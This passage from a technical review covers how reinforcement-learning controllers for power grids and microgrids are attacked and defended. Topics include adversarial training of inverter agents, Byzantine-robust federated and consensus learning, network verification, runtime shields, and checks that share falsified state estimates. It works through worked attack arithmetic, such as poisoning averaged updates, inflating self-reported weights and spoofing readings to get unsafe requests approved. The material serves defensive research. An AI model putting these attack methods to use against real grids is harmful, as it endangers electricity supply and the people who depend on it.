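The attacker changed the voltage setpoints at 20, 70 and 120 seconds. The agents had trained only on attacks against one inverter at a time, but they brought the voltages back within the desired limits when two of the three grid-forming inverters were under attack. In the most severe test, the attacker falsified the setpoints of all three. The agents kept the inverters stable and the voltages bounded, whereas the inverters lost stability without them when the setpoints fell together between 70 and 120 seconds.

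The attacker in these tests could add a false value to each setpoint but could not block the agent's correction or change its readings. Mukherjee and colleagues also assume that the false values are bounded and change only at discrete intervals. The result therefore does not mean that the agents can save a microgrid after an attacker has taken over every inverter. An attacker with control of an inverter's software could ignore the correction. The agents of Roberts and colleagues are designed for that case, since they never rely on a hijacked inverter to follow instructions.

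### Does robustness carry over?

An agent trained against one kind of manipulation may face another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examined this in 18 tasks. For each task, it combined 34 variants of the training settings, five random starts and 27 test conditions. One condition was normal operation, and the other 26 covered 13 types of disturbance, each tested both while it was active and after it had ended, to see whether the agents recovered.

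Six of the disturbance types falsified observations, six changed the agents' actions, and one altered the environment. In the voltage tasks, the environmental changes included changes in solar output and demand. Each observation or action disturbance was either random, chosen to do the most harm at each step, or learned by an attacking agent, and it affected either all agents slightly or one agent strongly.

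Agents that performed well in normal operation also tended to be robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Robustness also carried over poorly between types of disturbance (false observations, changed actions and altered environments), and between disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all agents. A utility therefore can't assume that agents that tolerate small errors in every meter will cope with one badly falsified meter.

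MADDPG, the method with central critics from the PowerNet comparison, coped better with changed actions, while two PPO-based methods coped better with false observations. The study attributes MADDPG's strength to the random noise it adds to actions throughout training. This fits Chung and Zhang's results, where agents coped best with disturbances like those they had trained on.

The study's evidence on whether resistance to one type of disturbance carries over to another is weaker than its wording suggests. It calls the types uncorrelated, but its statistical test shows only that correlations were lower between types than within them. Because most of the agents had trained without any disturbance, the correlations show that an ordinary agent's resistance to one disturbance is a poor guide to its resistance to another. They don't show that adversarial training against one disturbance gives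 no protection against another. The study does cite two cases in which such training failed to protect against a different disturbance. One method trained against changed actions remained vulnerable to false observations, and another trained against small disturbances to all agents failed when one agent faced a large one.

The evidence for voltage control is also indirect, because the main analysis pooled three voltage tasks with 15 tasks involving robot hands, drones and traffic. The study attributes the drawbacks of shared neural network weights in such tasks to inverters needing different strategies at different points in the grid. Roberts and colleagues used identical copies to simplify training, and may have lost some robustness as a result.

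The study recommends saving the version of the agents that scores best on normal performance, robustness and recovery combined, instead of the last version. This raised robustness by 13.6% on average. Part of the gain comes from selecting agents on the same qualities the study then uses to judge them. A developer should keep some attacks out of the selection and use them only for the final test.

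### What trained protection leaves exposed

Adversarial training protects an agent only to the extent that the simulated attacker resembles a real one. Chung and Zhang's bound of 0.1 pu is wide, but their attacker does not plan over a whole day, falsify battery levels or freeze a reading at its last value. The earlier test on a 14-bus grid showed how much more damage an attacker can do by learning when to act. None of these training methods comes with a proof that untested attacks will fail.

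Countering hijacked inverters also requires spare capacity, which an attacker can exhaust. Suppose all inverters on a feeder are the same size, rated 10% above their panels' peak output, and the attack comes at noon, when output peaks. A hijacked inverter can stop delivering active power and use its full 1.1 pu for reactive power, while an uncompromised one can provide only 0.46 pu of reactive power without cutting solar output. If the inverters are in equivalent locations, an attacker who controls 29% of them can match all the reactive power the rest can provide in this way. If the uncompromised inverters give up all their solar output, the threshold rises to 50%.

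The location of the inverters can make this worse. On the example street, suppose a hijacked inverter at the end injects 0.5 pu of reactive power and raises the voltage there by 0.05 pu. An inverter halfway along has half as much effect on the voltage at the end, so it has to absorb 1 pu to cancel the rise. This leaves the voltage in the middle 0.025 pu too low. Even with enough total capacity, the uncompromised inverters may only be able to shift the voltage error to another part of the street.

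A corrective agent also gives attackers something new to manipulate. If an attacker hijacks a few inverters and creates an oscillation at noon, agents at the other inverters may respond by cutting their solar output, so the attacker can lower output at plants it never hijacked. Falsifying the agents' readings to show an oscillation could have the same effect. The tests of curve-shifting and setpoint-correcting agents all assume that the agents' readings are true, and Chung and Zhang's hardened agent does not face hijacked inverters. A real attacker could hijack inverters and falsify readings at the same time.

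Limiting how far an agent can correct a setpoint reduces the harm it can do if deceived, but also the size of the attack it can cancel. An agent that may change a voltage setpoint by at most 0.05 pu can fully cancel a false change of up to that size. But an attacker who also deceives the agent can make it add to the false change, turning 0.05 pu into 0.10 pu. Because a deceived agent could do more harm with a wider limit, the designer has to set the limit outside the agent, where false readings cannot change it.

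## Joint learning when some participants are compromised

Joint learning gives an attacker another way to interfere, because false information from one participant can change the policies of all the others. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send arbitrary information, whether because it is faulty or because an attacker controls it.

### Why owners learn jointly

Agents trained on a single microgrid learn only from its history. That microgrid may never have lost a generator on a hot evening, while a similar one nearby has. If the two microgrids combine what their agents have learned, the agents on each benefit from both histories.

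Owners may also need each other's information to pursue a common goal. If sending power costs one microgrid 1 dollar and saves its neighbour 3, the pair gains 2 dollars, but an agent that receives only its own reward will avoid the transfer. Pooling their data would solve both problems, but owners may want to keep their costs, customers' consumption and equipment private. They therefore exchange the weights of their neural networks, or changes to those weights.

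In federated learning, a central server sends every participant the same model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. The microgrid agents that learned to correct false setpoints shared their critics this way. Consensus learning has no server. Each participant sends its weights to its neighbours, averages what it receives with its own weights and adds its own learning step. Over many rounds, information spreads through the network and the participants' weights converge.

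An attacker who takes over the server controls everything the participants receive. Consensus has no single point of failure, but each participant must judge messages from only a few neighbours, and a compromised participant can send different false information to each neighbour.

### How one participant can corrupt an average

Suppose five microgrids propose changes to the same weight: 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The four honest proposals average 1.0, but the attacker's 10 raises the average to 2.8. An attacker who can guess the honest values can move the average to any target T by sending 5T − 4. For example, sending −14 produces an average of −2.

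A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Here that leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.03. Whatever the fifth microgrid sends, the result stays between 0.97 and 1.03.

This protection fails if there are more attackers than trimmed values. If the microgrid that proposed 1.1 also sends 10, trimming removes only one of the two false values and the result is 4. *Federated Learning* (2021) notes that robust combining methods generally need to know the largest possible share of unreliable participants. The method lets false values through if the designer's estimate of this share is too low and discards honest information if it is too high.

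### Trimming among neighbours

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) applies trimming to consensus learning of a critic for a fixed policy. For each weight, an agent collects its neighbours' values, discards the q highest and the q lowest, and averages the rest with its own value. It then adds its own learning step. q must be at least the number of compromised neighbours, and an agent needs at least 2q + 1 neighbours for any of their values to remain after trimming.

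The rule does not always remove a false value, but any that survives lies between two discarded honest values, one higher and one lower. It therefore equals a weighted average of those two values and can't move the result outside the range of honest values. However, each agent also discards at least q honest values every time. Wu and colleagues show that the remaining error depends on how much the participants' rewards differ and on how the network is connected.

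Having enough neighbours does not guarantee agreement. For example, eight agents might form two groups of four, with each agent linked to the other three in its group and to one agent in the other group. If one group has settled on a value of 1 and the other on 2, then with q = 1 every agent discards the only value it receives from the other group as an extreme. The groups never agree, even though no agent is compromised.

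*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the network to be (2H + 1)-robust, where H is the largest number of compromised neighbours an honest agent may have. This means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with 2H + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. When H = 1, the network needs at least five agents, even if every agent is linked to every other.

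Under this condition, Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' critics agree on a bounded estimate and that these agents' policies end up in a bounded region around a local optimum for the honest agents' average reward. The proof assumes linear critics and compromised agents whose behaviour eventually stops changing. It also assumes that every agent observes the whole system's state and everyone's actions, which an inverter that measures only its own terminals cannot do.

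Guarantees weaken when agents exchange many numbers, because an attacker can shift each number slightly while staying within the range of honest values. For example, if a critic estimates reward as a weighted sum of 100 features that all equal 1, an attacker who raises every weight by 0.03 raises the estimate by 3. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically change it by only 0.3.

Removing the attacker's influence entirely would take an impractical number of participants. Figura and colleagues cite a result for the simpler task of agreeing on an average list of numbers, in which the number of reliable participants has to grow in proportion to the number of compromised ones multiplied by the length of the list. For a neural network with thousands of weights, that means thousands of reliable participants for each compromised one.

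In their own method, each agent uses the weights it receives from a neighbour to estimate how far that neighbour's prediction was from the reward that followed, and trims these estimates instead of the weights. An attacker may send thousands of false weights, but they affect learning only through one number at each step. This makes an effective attack harder, although the proof still guarantees convergence only to a region around the optimum.

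### Exact convergence when only the links are compromised

Exact convergence is generally impossible if participants may lie. Each microgrid's reward is private, so the others can't tell a false report from an unusual but true one. Two papers from 2026 achieve exact convergence by assuming that all participants are honest and that an attacker can alter only the messages between them.

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) is about Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. Agents send their estimates to their neighbours, which pass them on, so an agent may receive the same estimate by several routes. It accepts the estimate only if enough copies match.

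If an attacker can corrupt F links in each of the two rounds of messages, at most 3F copies of any estimate can be false. Up to 2F agents receive a false copy in the first round and pass it on, and the attacker can insert F more in the second. An agent therefore accepts an estimate only after receiving 3F + 1 matching copies. The proof requires any two agents to have either no shared routes or at least 6F + 1, counting a direct link, so that enough true copies get through. The pairs with enough routes must also connect the whole network. Lee and Panagou prove that every agent's estimates then converge to the optimal values with probability 1, whereas earlier trimming methods generally guaranteed only near-optimal ones.

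This takes many links. With F = 1, the network needs at least eight agents, and Lee and Panagou's construction for ten agents uses 42 of the 45 possible links. In their test, ten simulated robots had to learn which pair should carry out each of six tasks while an attacker corrupted one link per round. The new method found the best pair for all six tasks, and the trimming method found it for two.

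*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also by Lee and Panagou, extends the idea to actor-critic learning on networks whose links change over time. The paper proves that linear critics converge to exactly the values they would reach without an attack. Each policy converges to a stable point of the attack-free learning process, which may be only a local optimum.

According to the proof, trimming leaves two errors. False values within the accepted range still bias the average. Trimming also makes the exchange one-sided, since an agent may keep its neighbour's value while the neighbour discards the agent's, so some agents' rewards count for more than others'. Matching copies removes both errors.

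The second method needs only 2F + 1 shared routes, partly because it assumes the attacker corrupts at most F transmissions over both rounds combined. In simulations, ten agents that had to form a circle earned about the same reward with this method as when learning without an attack, and less with either of two trimming methods. These agents used neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

Digital signatures would protect against altered messages with less overhead, unless the attacker has stolen a key. Neither signatures nor checking that copies match helps if a compromised microgrid sends the same false estimate to everyone.

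### BR-FedMAPPO

Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, address compromised participants with BR-FedMAPPO, a system that trains one agent per microgrid using a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation. The agents defend against false data while keeping operating costs down.

Each agent controls the reactance of certain lines, the power of its batteries, the power exchange it requests with each neighbour, and a signal between 0 and 1 for disconnecting from the other microgrids. If this signal exceeds a threshold, the microgrid runs as an island for at least a minimum time. All four actions affect the voltage, but the agent does not set voltage or frequency references.

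Changing the reactances exposes attackers who have studied the grid. Suppose a line has a reactance of 0.1 pu and an attacker falsifies readings to show an angle difference of 0.02 radians across it and a flow of 0.2 pu. These readings are consistent with that reactance, so they pass a standard check. But if the agent has raised the reactance to 0.11 pu, the same angle difference should produce a flow of only about 0.18 pu, and the mismatch reveals the attack.

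The microgrids have different numbers of batteries and adjustable lines, so their agents cannot share a whole policy. Instead, each policy has an encoder that turns measurements into a short list of numbers and an action head that turns that list into commands. The microgrids train the encoder jointly but keep their action heads and critics private, which also hides how many devices each microgrid has. Each microgrid adds random noise to its encoder update before sending it, to make its data harder to reconstruct.

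The server combines the updates in two stages. It first takes a trimmed mean of each weight, discarding a quarter of the values at each end. It then weights participants by

wᵢ = Rᵢ qᵢ / Σⱼ Rⱼ qⱼ,

where Rᵢ is participant i's average reward and qᵢ its detection quality, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the microgrid misses attacks or raises false alarms. The published formula does not explain how the stages fit together. A trimmed mean merges all the updates into one, and weights that add up to 1 would leave it unchanged. The weights can matter only if the server applies them to individual updates that survive the trimming.

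Peivand and Nosratabadi state that learning converges if fewer than a quarter of the participants are compromised. Both of their test systems have four microgrids, so one compromised microgrid is already a quarter of the participants. The guarantee therefore does not cover any attack on joint learning in their tests. It would cover one compromised microgrid only in a system of at least five.

The proof they cite for this condition is also a poor fit. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) analyses a method without a server, in which each participant accepts only models close to its own. Its theorems assume that honest participants draw their data from the same distribution and stay connected to one another, and do not mention a limit of one quarter. Microgrids with different equipment would not meet the first assumption.

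Even without this guarantee, a trimmed mean can exclude one extreme update out of four. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested such rules on groups of four to six hospitals and notes that with four participants and one attacker, the trimmed mean is the same as the median. Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours, needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker.

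### What the BR-FedMAPPO tests found

Peivand and Nosratabadi tested their rule on two systems of four microgrids, one in which each microgrid was a 30-bus network and one in which each was a 118-bus network. When they injected malicious updates, the rule reduced the error in the combined update by 98.6% compared with plain averaging. But these updates deviated by about 22 to 131 times the size of a normal update, so any trimming rule should have removed them. A more demanding test would use false updates that stay within the normal spread.

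The paper also compares the controllers that each rule produced. Recall is the share of attacked time steps that the microgrids flagged.

| Rule | Reward, 30-bus | Reward, 118-bus | Recall, 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1,797 | 1,083 | 56.5% |
| Median | 1,783 | 929 | 59.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 1,768 | 1,100 | 57.1% |
| Krum | 1,818 | 1,114 | 57.1% |
| Weighting by reward and detection | 1,807 | 980 | 58.4% |

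Krum earned the highest reward on both systems. Plain averaging did about as well as the robust rules, which suggests that these runs contained no serious poisoning. They therefore provide little evidence about which rule to choose when a participant is compromised.

On the 118-bus system, joint training raised average recall slightly, from 54.6% with separate training to 55.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.8% to 14.2% of attack-free steps. The benefit was clearest when an agent moved to a microgrid it had not trained on. Its recall fell by 1.6 percentage points after joint training, compared with 5.4 after separate training.

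The 118-bus microgrids disconnected 4,649 times with joint training and 2,811 times without it. Peivand and Nosratabadi consider this justified because 77.8% of the disconnections coincided with an attack. However, their average figures for recall, false alarms and correct alarms imply that an attack was under way in roughly 79% of all steps, so disconnecting at random would have produced about the same percentage.

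### Can participants falsify their own scores?

Each BR-FedMAPPO participant calculates its own reward and detection quality and sends them to the server, which has no raw data to check them against. Suppose three honest microgrids each report a reward of 1,000 and a detection quality of 0.64. A compromised microgrid reports a reward of 10,000 and a perfect score of 1. Its weight is then

10,000 / (10,000 + 3 × 640) = 84%.

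It would have had 25% if its figures had been honest and similar to the others'. Trimming would still exclude its extreme values, but a false update within the normal range could dominate the result.

*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes the same weakness in ordinary federated learning, where servers often weight participants by the amount of data they claim to have. In Malkani's experiments with a group of six dermatology centres, one centre held 53% of the training images, so weighting by data gave it complete control of a weighted median. When that centre attacked, the rules that depended on weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points more accuracy than if the centre had been absent.

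A server could cap the reported rewards, or ignore them and score each update in its own simulation. Using a single simulation would favour microgrids that resemble it.

### Honest microgrids that look like outliers

Robust rules depend on honest participants sending similar updates. Suppose that, of four honest microgrids, three rely on solar power and propose 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a weight, while the fourth relies on wind and needs 3.0. Dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest gives 1.05 and discards the wind microgrid's update. If its updates differ in the same way every round, the shared model never learns from them.

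Malkani found that median and trimming rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In one group this was the smallest hospital, but in two others it tended to be a larger one with more data.

Private action heads reduce the problem in BR-FedMAPPO because each microgrid can adapt its commands to its own equipment, but the shared encoder still has to suit all of them. *Federated Learning* suggests grouping similar participants and trimming within each group, but splitting four microgrids into two pairs would make each group too small to trim.

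### Harmful power from a compromised inverter

A trimmed mean protects the weights that participants share but not the electrical network that connects them. A compromised inverter can send correct updates and still absorb reactive power while the voltage is low. Figura and colleagues acknowledge that harmful actions are difficult to resist in their setting. They define success as learning the best policy for a system in which the compromised agents keep acting.

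A policy that learns to compensate for a compromised inverter can itself become a weakness. If the compromised inverter steadily absorbs 0.2 pu of reactive power throughout training on a live grid, the others may learn to supply 0.2 pu more. If the compromised inverter then stops, the voltage on a line with a reactance of 0.1 pu jumps by about 0.02 pu until the other inverters react. Freezing the policy after training prevents the compromised inverter from corrupting it further, but does not prevent this jump.

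BR-FedMAPPO can contain harmful power by disconnecting a microgrid, but that microgrid's own agent sends the signal to disconnect. The tests assume the attacker only falsifies measurements. An attacker who controls the agent could keep the microgrid connected and request harmful exchanges. The simulation settles each exchange halfway between the two sides' requests, so a compromised microgrid that asks for 2 MW receives 1 MW even if its neighbour offers nothing. The neighbour can cancel the exchange by also asking to receive 2 MW, or it can disconnect itself, but disconnecting also cuts its links to the honest microgrids.

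## Proofs before deployment and checks during operation

After training, engineers can try to prove how the policy behaves before they install it. Once it is running, they can check each command before it reaches the inverter. The monotone controllers described earlier are stable by construction, but an ordinary neural network needs a separate proof.

### Finding a network's worst output

Tests cover a finite number of inputs and can miss a dangerous one. Suppose an agent's network turns a voltage deviation into a change in reactive power, using three rectified linear units with thresholds at 0.030, 0.031 and 0.032 pu and weights of 400, −800 and 400. Its output is zero except between 0.030 and 0.032 pu, where it spikes to 0.4 pu. An engineer who tests the network at every multiple of 0.005 pu gets zero each time.

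Verification software finds the spike by solving an optimisation problem: which permitted input gives the largest output? The sums and weights in a network are linear, so a solver handles them easily. The units are harder because each one either outputs zero or passes its input on. For a unit with input x and output z = max(x, 0), the solver adds a variable r that must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

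z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ U r, z ≤ x − L (1 − r).

L is a lower bound on x, below zero, and U is an upper bound, above zero. If r = 0, the first and third conditions force z to be zero. If r = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal x. The conditions therefore reproduce the unit exactly, and the solver can search over the inputs and the values of r together. In the example, the values of r have four possible combinations, one for each straight segment of the output, and the highest output on any segment is 0.4 pu.

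This formulation is called a mixed-integer linear program. The number of combinations doubles with each added unit. Solvers can rule out most of them without examining each one, but large networks remain difficult.

In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis introduced the method to power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe, and the solver calculated how far the inputs could move from a given point before the classification changed. For a 400-unit network on a 162-bus system, the solver had not finished after 50 minutes. After they retrained the network with 80% of its weights set to zero, the solver took about 22 seconds, and the network was just as accurate on test data.

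A proof of this kind shows how the network classifies operating points, but those classifications may be wrong for the grid. On a 9-bus system, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis started from the point where every input was at its minimum. They proved that one network classified every point within 32.7% of the input range as safe, although the actual safe region ended at about 31.7%. The search can also find such mistakes. After the researchers added 1,152 misclassified points to the training data, the network's accuracy on new data rose from 97.8% to 99.5%.

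A grid has hundreds or thousands of limits, and checking them one at a time is slow. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, used the identity

min(x, y) = x − max(x − y, 0),

whose last term is itself a rectified linear unit. Extra layers built from it calculate the smallest margin to any limit, so a single run can check all the limits at once. With a specialised verifier on graphics processors, they reported speed-ups that could exceed 100 times over a general-purpose solver.

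Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, verified networks for systems of 57 to 793 buses. These networks predict the cheapest operating point that respects the grid's limits, for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The verifier encloses each unit between straight lines, which quickly gives an upper bound on the worst violation, and then splits the problem into smaller cases to tighten the bound. Giraud and colleagues also used the quick version during training, so that the network learned to reduce its own worst case. These are the largest voltage violations on the 793-bus system:

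| Network | Found in 5,000 test samples | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.01 pu | 53.0 pu |
| Training that penalises the bound | 0.05 pu | 0.35 pu |

An engineer who relied on samples would have chosen the ordinary network. Yet the verifier could not rule out that this network would predict a voltage of 53 pu, which is physically impossible. For the second network, the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35 pu. Giraud and colleagues concede that 0.35 pu may still be too much for widespread use. The second network also took 28 hours to train instead of 20, and its predictions matched the demand at individual buses less closely.

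### From one output to the closed loop

Giraud and colleagues' networks predict an operating point from the loads, whereas a controller acts repeatedly on a changing grid. A bound on a controller's output therefore proves little. For example, two agents could act on a line with a reactance of 0.1 pu, one with a gain of 5 and the other with a gain of −5. For voltage deviations up to 0.04 pu, both change the reactive power by at most 0.2 pu per step, so a verifier gives them the same bound. But the first agent halves the deviation at each step, while the second multiplies it by 1.5.

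A proof about the closed loop has to follow the grid from one step to the next. One way is to choose a range of states and show that no step leads out of it. If the deviation e is at most 0.04 pu and the policy is u, the solver looks for the largest possible size of

e − X u(e).

If a voltage that starts within 0.04 pu of nominal is always within 0.04 pu after one control step, it can never leave that range. With X = 0.1 pu and a gain of 15, the largest deviation after one step is 0.02 pu. With a gain of 25 it is 0.06 pu, and the proof fails. Software that verifies neural networks can search for this maximum, because the feeder equation acts as one more linear layer after the neural network.

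The solver can treat an attack on the readings as one more unknown. If an attacker can shift a reading by up to b, the solver examines e − X u(e + b) instead. With a gain of 15 and b = 0.01 pu, the largest deviation after a step is 0.035 pu, so the range remains safe. With b = 0.02 pu, the largest deviation is 0.05 pu, and the solver can no longer certify the range.

### Droop control under sensor and actuator attack

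Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026), in *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, worked out a proof of this kind for whole feeders with droop control. Their attacker can falsify the voltage readings and also change the reactive power that the inverters inject. Each inverter follows

τ dq/dt = K(y) − q,

where q is its reactive power command, y the voltage error it receives, K its droop curve and τ its response time. (The paper measures the error as a difference between squared voltages, which keeps the feeder model linear.)

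For example, suppose a single inverter's droop curve outputs only values between −0.3 and 0.3 pu. A command that reaches either limit can only stay there or move back toward zero, so the command always stays within this range, even if every reading is false. Suppose the attacker can also add up to 0.1 pu to the power the inverter injects. On a line with X = 0.1 pu, the inverter and the attacker together can move the voltage by at most 0.04 pu. If changes in load and sunshine add another 0.01 pu, the voltage stays within 5% of nominal.

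On a feeder with several inverters, this reasoning would have to assume that all of them push the voltage in the same direction at full power. That is usually too pessimistic, because droop pushes back as the voltage moves. Pantazis and colleagues therefore look for a smaller set of commands, the ellipsoid

qᵀ P q ≤ 1,

where q now lists all the inverters' commands and P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. With two inverters, it is an oval on a chart of one command against the other. The proof has to show that, at every point on its surface, no permitted attack or disturbance can push the commands outwards.

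To do this, Pantazis and colleagues write every assumption as a quadratic expression that is zero or negative whenever the assumption holds. F_s stands for the limits on the droop curve's slope, F_a for the limit on the attack, and F_j for the limit on the disturbance at customer j. F_b is zero on the ellipsoid's surface, and F₀ is the rate at which qᵀPq changes. A solver then looks for a matrix P and multipliers for which

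F₀ + α F_b ≤ β F_a + F_s + Σⱼ γⱼ F_j

always holds, with β and every γⱼ at least zero. On the surface, F_b disappears and everything on the right is zero or negative, so F₀ cannot be positive. The commands therefore cannot move outwards. Because every term is quadratic, the whole condition reduces to a linear matrix inequality once α is fixed, and the researchers find α by trying a series of values.

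The attacker changes the injection after the controller issues its command, so keeping the commands inside the ellipsoid is not enough. Further inequalities ensure that, everywhere in the ellipsoid, the altered injections stay within the inverters' ratings and every customer's voltage stays within its limits.

The test feeder had five customers, a nominal voltage of 230 V and a permitted range of 218.5 to 241.5 V. The attacker could cut every inverter's injection to half its command and add reactive power, up to 70% of the inverter's reactive capacity. It could also shift a voltage reading by about 2 V, plus an amount proportional to the inverter's command. The limits on the added power and the 2 V shifts applied jointly, so the attacker could not reach all of them at once. The solver found a valid ellipsoid, and the voltages and injections stayed within their limits in a 20-second simulation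 of one attack.

The certificate is stronger evidence than the simulation because it covers every permitted attack, but it applies only to the linear feeder model. The false readings were also modest, since Chung and Zhang's attacker could shift a reading by only 10% of nominal. Pantazis and colleagues point out that if the solver finds no ellipsoid, that does not prove the feeder unsafe. The feeder may be safe for reasons that this kind of proof cannot capture.

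The paper covers only droop, but its proof requires just three things of the curve: the output must be zero when the error is zero, the slope must stay between zero and a known limit, and the total output must be bounded. A learned curve that meets these conditions should qualify for the same proof. Yuan and colleagues' learned volt-var curves nearly qualify, because their inverters also move gradually towards the value on the curve. The curves would have to pass through zero at the reference voltage, and the proof would need adapting to the inverters' discrete steps. Cui and colleagues' incremental voltage rule does not qualify, because it keeps adding corrections and has no fixed curve for the total. An agent like PowerNet's does not qualify either, because its output depends on memory and on neighbours' messages.

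### Limits, projection and barrier functions

Every proof depends on a model that may be wrong. A runtime check tests the agent's commands while the grid is operating, and it works the same way regardless of how the agent was trained.

The simplest check limits each output and how fast it may change. It would have stopped PowerNet's agents from choosing a voltage reference of 1.14 pu. But separate limits can miss a bad combination, such as the earlier command of 80 kW and 80 kvar to a 100 kVA inverter.

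Projection replaces such a command with the nearest one that satisfies all the limits together:

minimise ‖a − a_agent‖² over all permitted actions a.

Here the nearest permitted point is 70.7 kW and 70.7 kvar. If the owner prefers to keep the active power, the designer can give changes in active power more weight, which moves the result towards 80 kW and 60 kvar. Liu and colleagues' check on their battery agent works similarly.

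Limits on a command do not guarantee that the grid stays within its own limits. Barrier functions address this. The designer chooses a function h that is positive when the grid is safe and zero at the edge of the safe range. The check then permits only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it has to fall more and more slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all.

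For a frequency limit of 59.5 Hz, h can be f − 59.5. In the earlier one-bus example, with M = 8 seconds, damping of 1 and a loss of 0.1 pu of generation, the swing equation gives the least power that the inverters have to supply. With α = 1 per second:

| Frequency | Minimum power from the inverters |
|---|---|
| 59.9 Hz | 0.045 pu |
| 59.7 Hz | 0.068 pu |
| 59.5 Hz | 0.092 pu |

The check raises the agent's command to this minimum if it is lower and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Near the limit, this prevents an agent from saving its battery during a deep fall in frequency, as in the earlier example of a weakening response.

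The guarantee depends on knowing the size of the loss. If the grid has lost 0.15 pu and the check assumes 0.1 pu, every figure in the table is 0.05 pu too low and the frequency falls below the limit. The inverters must also be able to deliver the power. If they can supply only 0.06 pu, no action meets the condition at 59.7 Hz, and the check can only command full output.

### Simulating an action before it happens

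A check can also simulate the agent's proposed action and block it if the result breaks a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such a check, called a shield, on agents that disconnect transmission lines to relieve overloads. These agents do not control voltage or frequency. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with "do nothing" if any line would exceed 98% of its thermal limit.

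The agents trained on a 14-bus grid. The table shows averages over 20 test runs of at most 200 steps each, in which a line failed. A peak loading above 1 means a line was overloaded. The two-level agent's upper layer chooses a goal for the network's layout, and its lower layer carries it out.

| Agent | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
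| Single-level, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Even with the shield in place, the single-level agent overloaded lines by an average of 14% at the peak (second row), which contradicts Malik's description of the shield as enforcing hard limits regardless of the quality of the policy. This is probably because doing nothing was also unsafe. After a line fails, the others may already be overloaded, and blocking the agent's actions does not relieve them.

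The shield also made little difference on a larger grid, where the single-level agent survived all 200 steps without it. Peak loading was 0.88 without the shield and 0.91 with it. Malik's preprint is weak evidence in other respects too, since it still contains a drafting note to insert the charts.

### Switching to a fallback controller

When a monitor detects that an agent's commands keep failing the check, or that the agent's data has stopped arriving, it can hand control of the inverter to fixed droop or a volt-var curve. The inverter then keeps responding to voltage or frequency, which is better than holding a setpoint that may already be wrong.

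If the agent has set the reactive power to 0.3 pu and the curve gives 0.1 pu at the present voltage, an immediate handover to the curve changes the voltage by 0.02 pu on a line with X = 0.1 pu. Many inverters switching together would cause a much larger jump, so each should change its output gradually. The monitor should also wait before it returns control to the agent, or the inverter may alternate between the two controllers and create a new oscillation.

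The fallback must be able to recover the grid from whatever state the agent has left it in. A droop curve certified by Pantazis and colleagues' method would be suitable, since its guarantee allows for an attack. But the guarantee holds only if the commands start inside the ellipsoid. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback before the agent's commands leave that region, even if every voltage still looks normal.

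### When the check shares the agent's evidence

All these checks require information about the state of the grid. If a check gets that information from the same source as the agent, false data can cause errors in both.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem on a distribution feeder where the operator limits how much power solar plants may export. An agent asks to raise some of these limits. The operator's software simulates the request in a model of the feeder and approves it if no simulated voltage exceeds 1.05 pu. Both the agent and the check use a state estimate, which is the set of voltages that best fits the data from a few utility sensors, load forecasts and readings that the solar plants send through their vendors' cloud services.

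Operators normally look for false data by checking how well each measurement fits the estimate. This works poorly for the solar plants because few other measurements cover the same part of the feeder, so the estimate follows what the plants report. For a typical plant, only about 1% of a change in its reported active power shows up as a mismatch.

Suppose the voltage at one bus is 1.044 pu and the request would raise it by 0.012 pu, to 1.056 pu. If an attacker lowers the estimate to 1.036 pu, the check predicts 1.048 pu and approves the request. If the check instead used a separate meter that reads 1.044 pu, it would reject it.

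Xia tested this on a simulated 123-bus feeder with 26 solar plants and 1,654 requests, some with false data and others with errors in the utility's records. All the requests were close to the limit, with true final voltages between 1.04 and 1.065 pu. The attacker controlled the data from every solar plant and knew the operator's model. The ordinary check would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests in this attack if the data had been true, but it approved 95% of them with the false data.

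| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Meter readings compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Final voltage recalculated from meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

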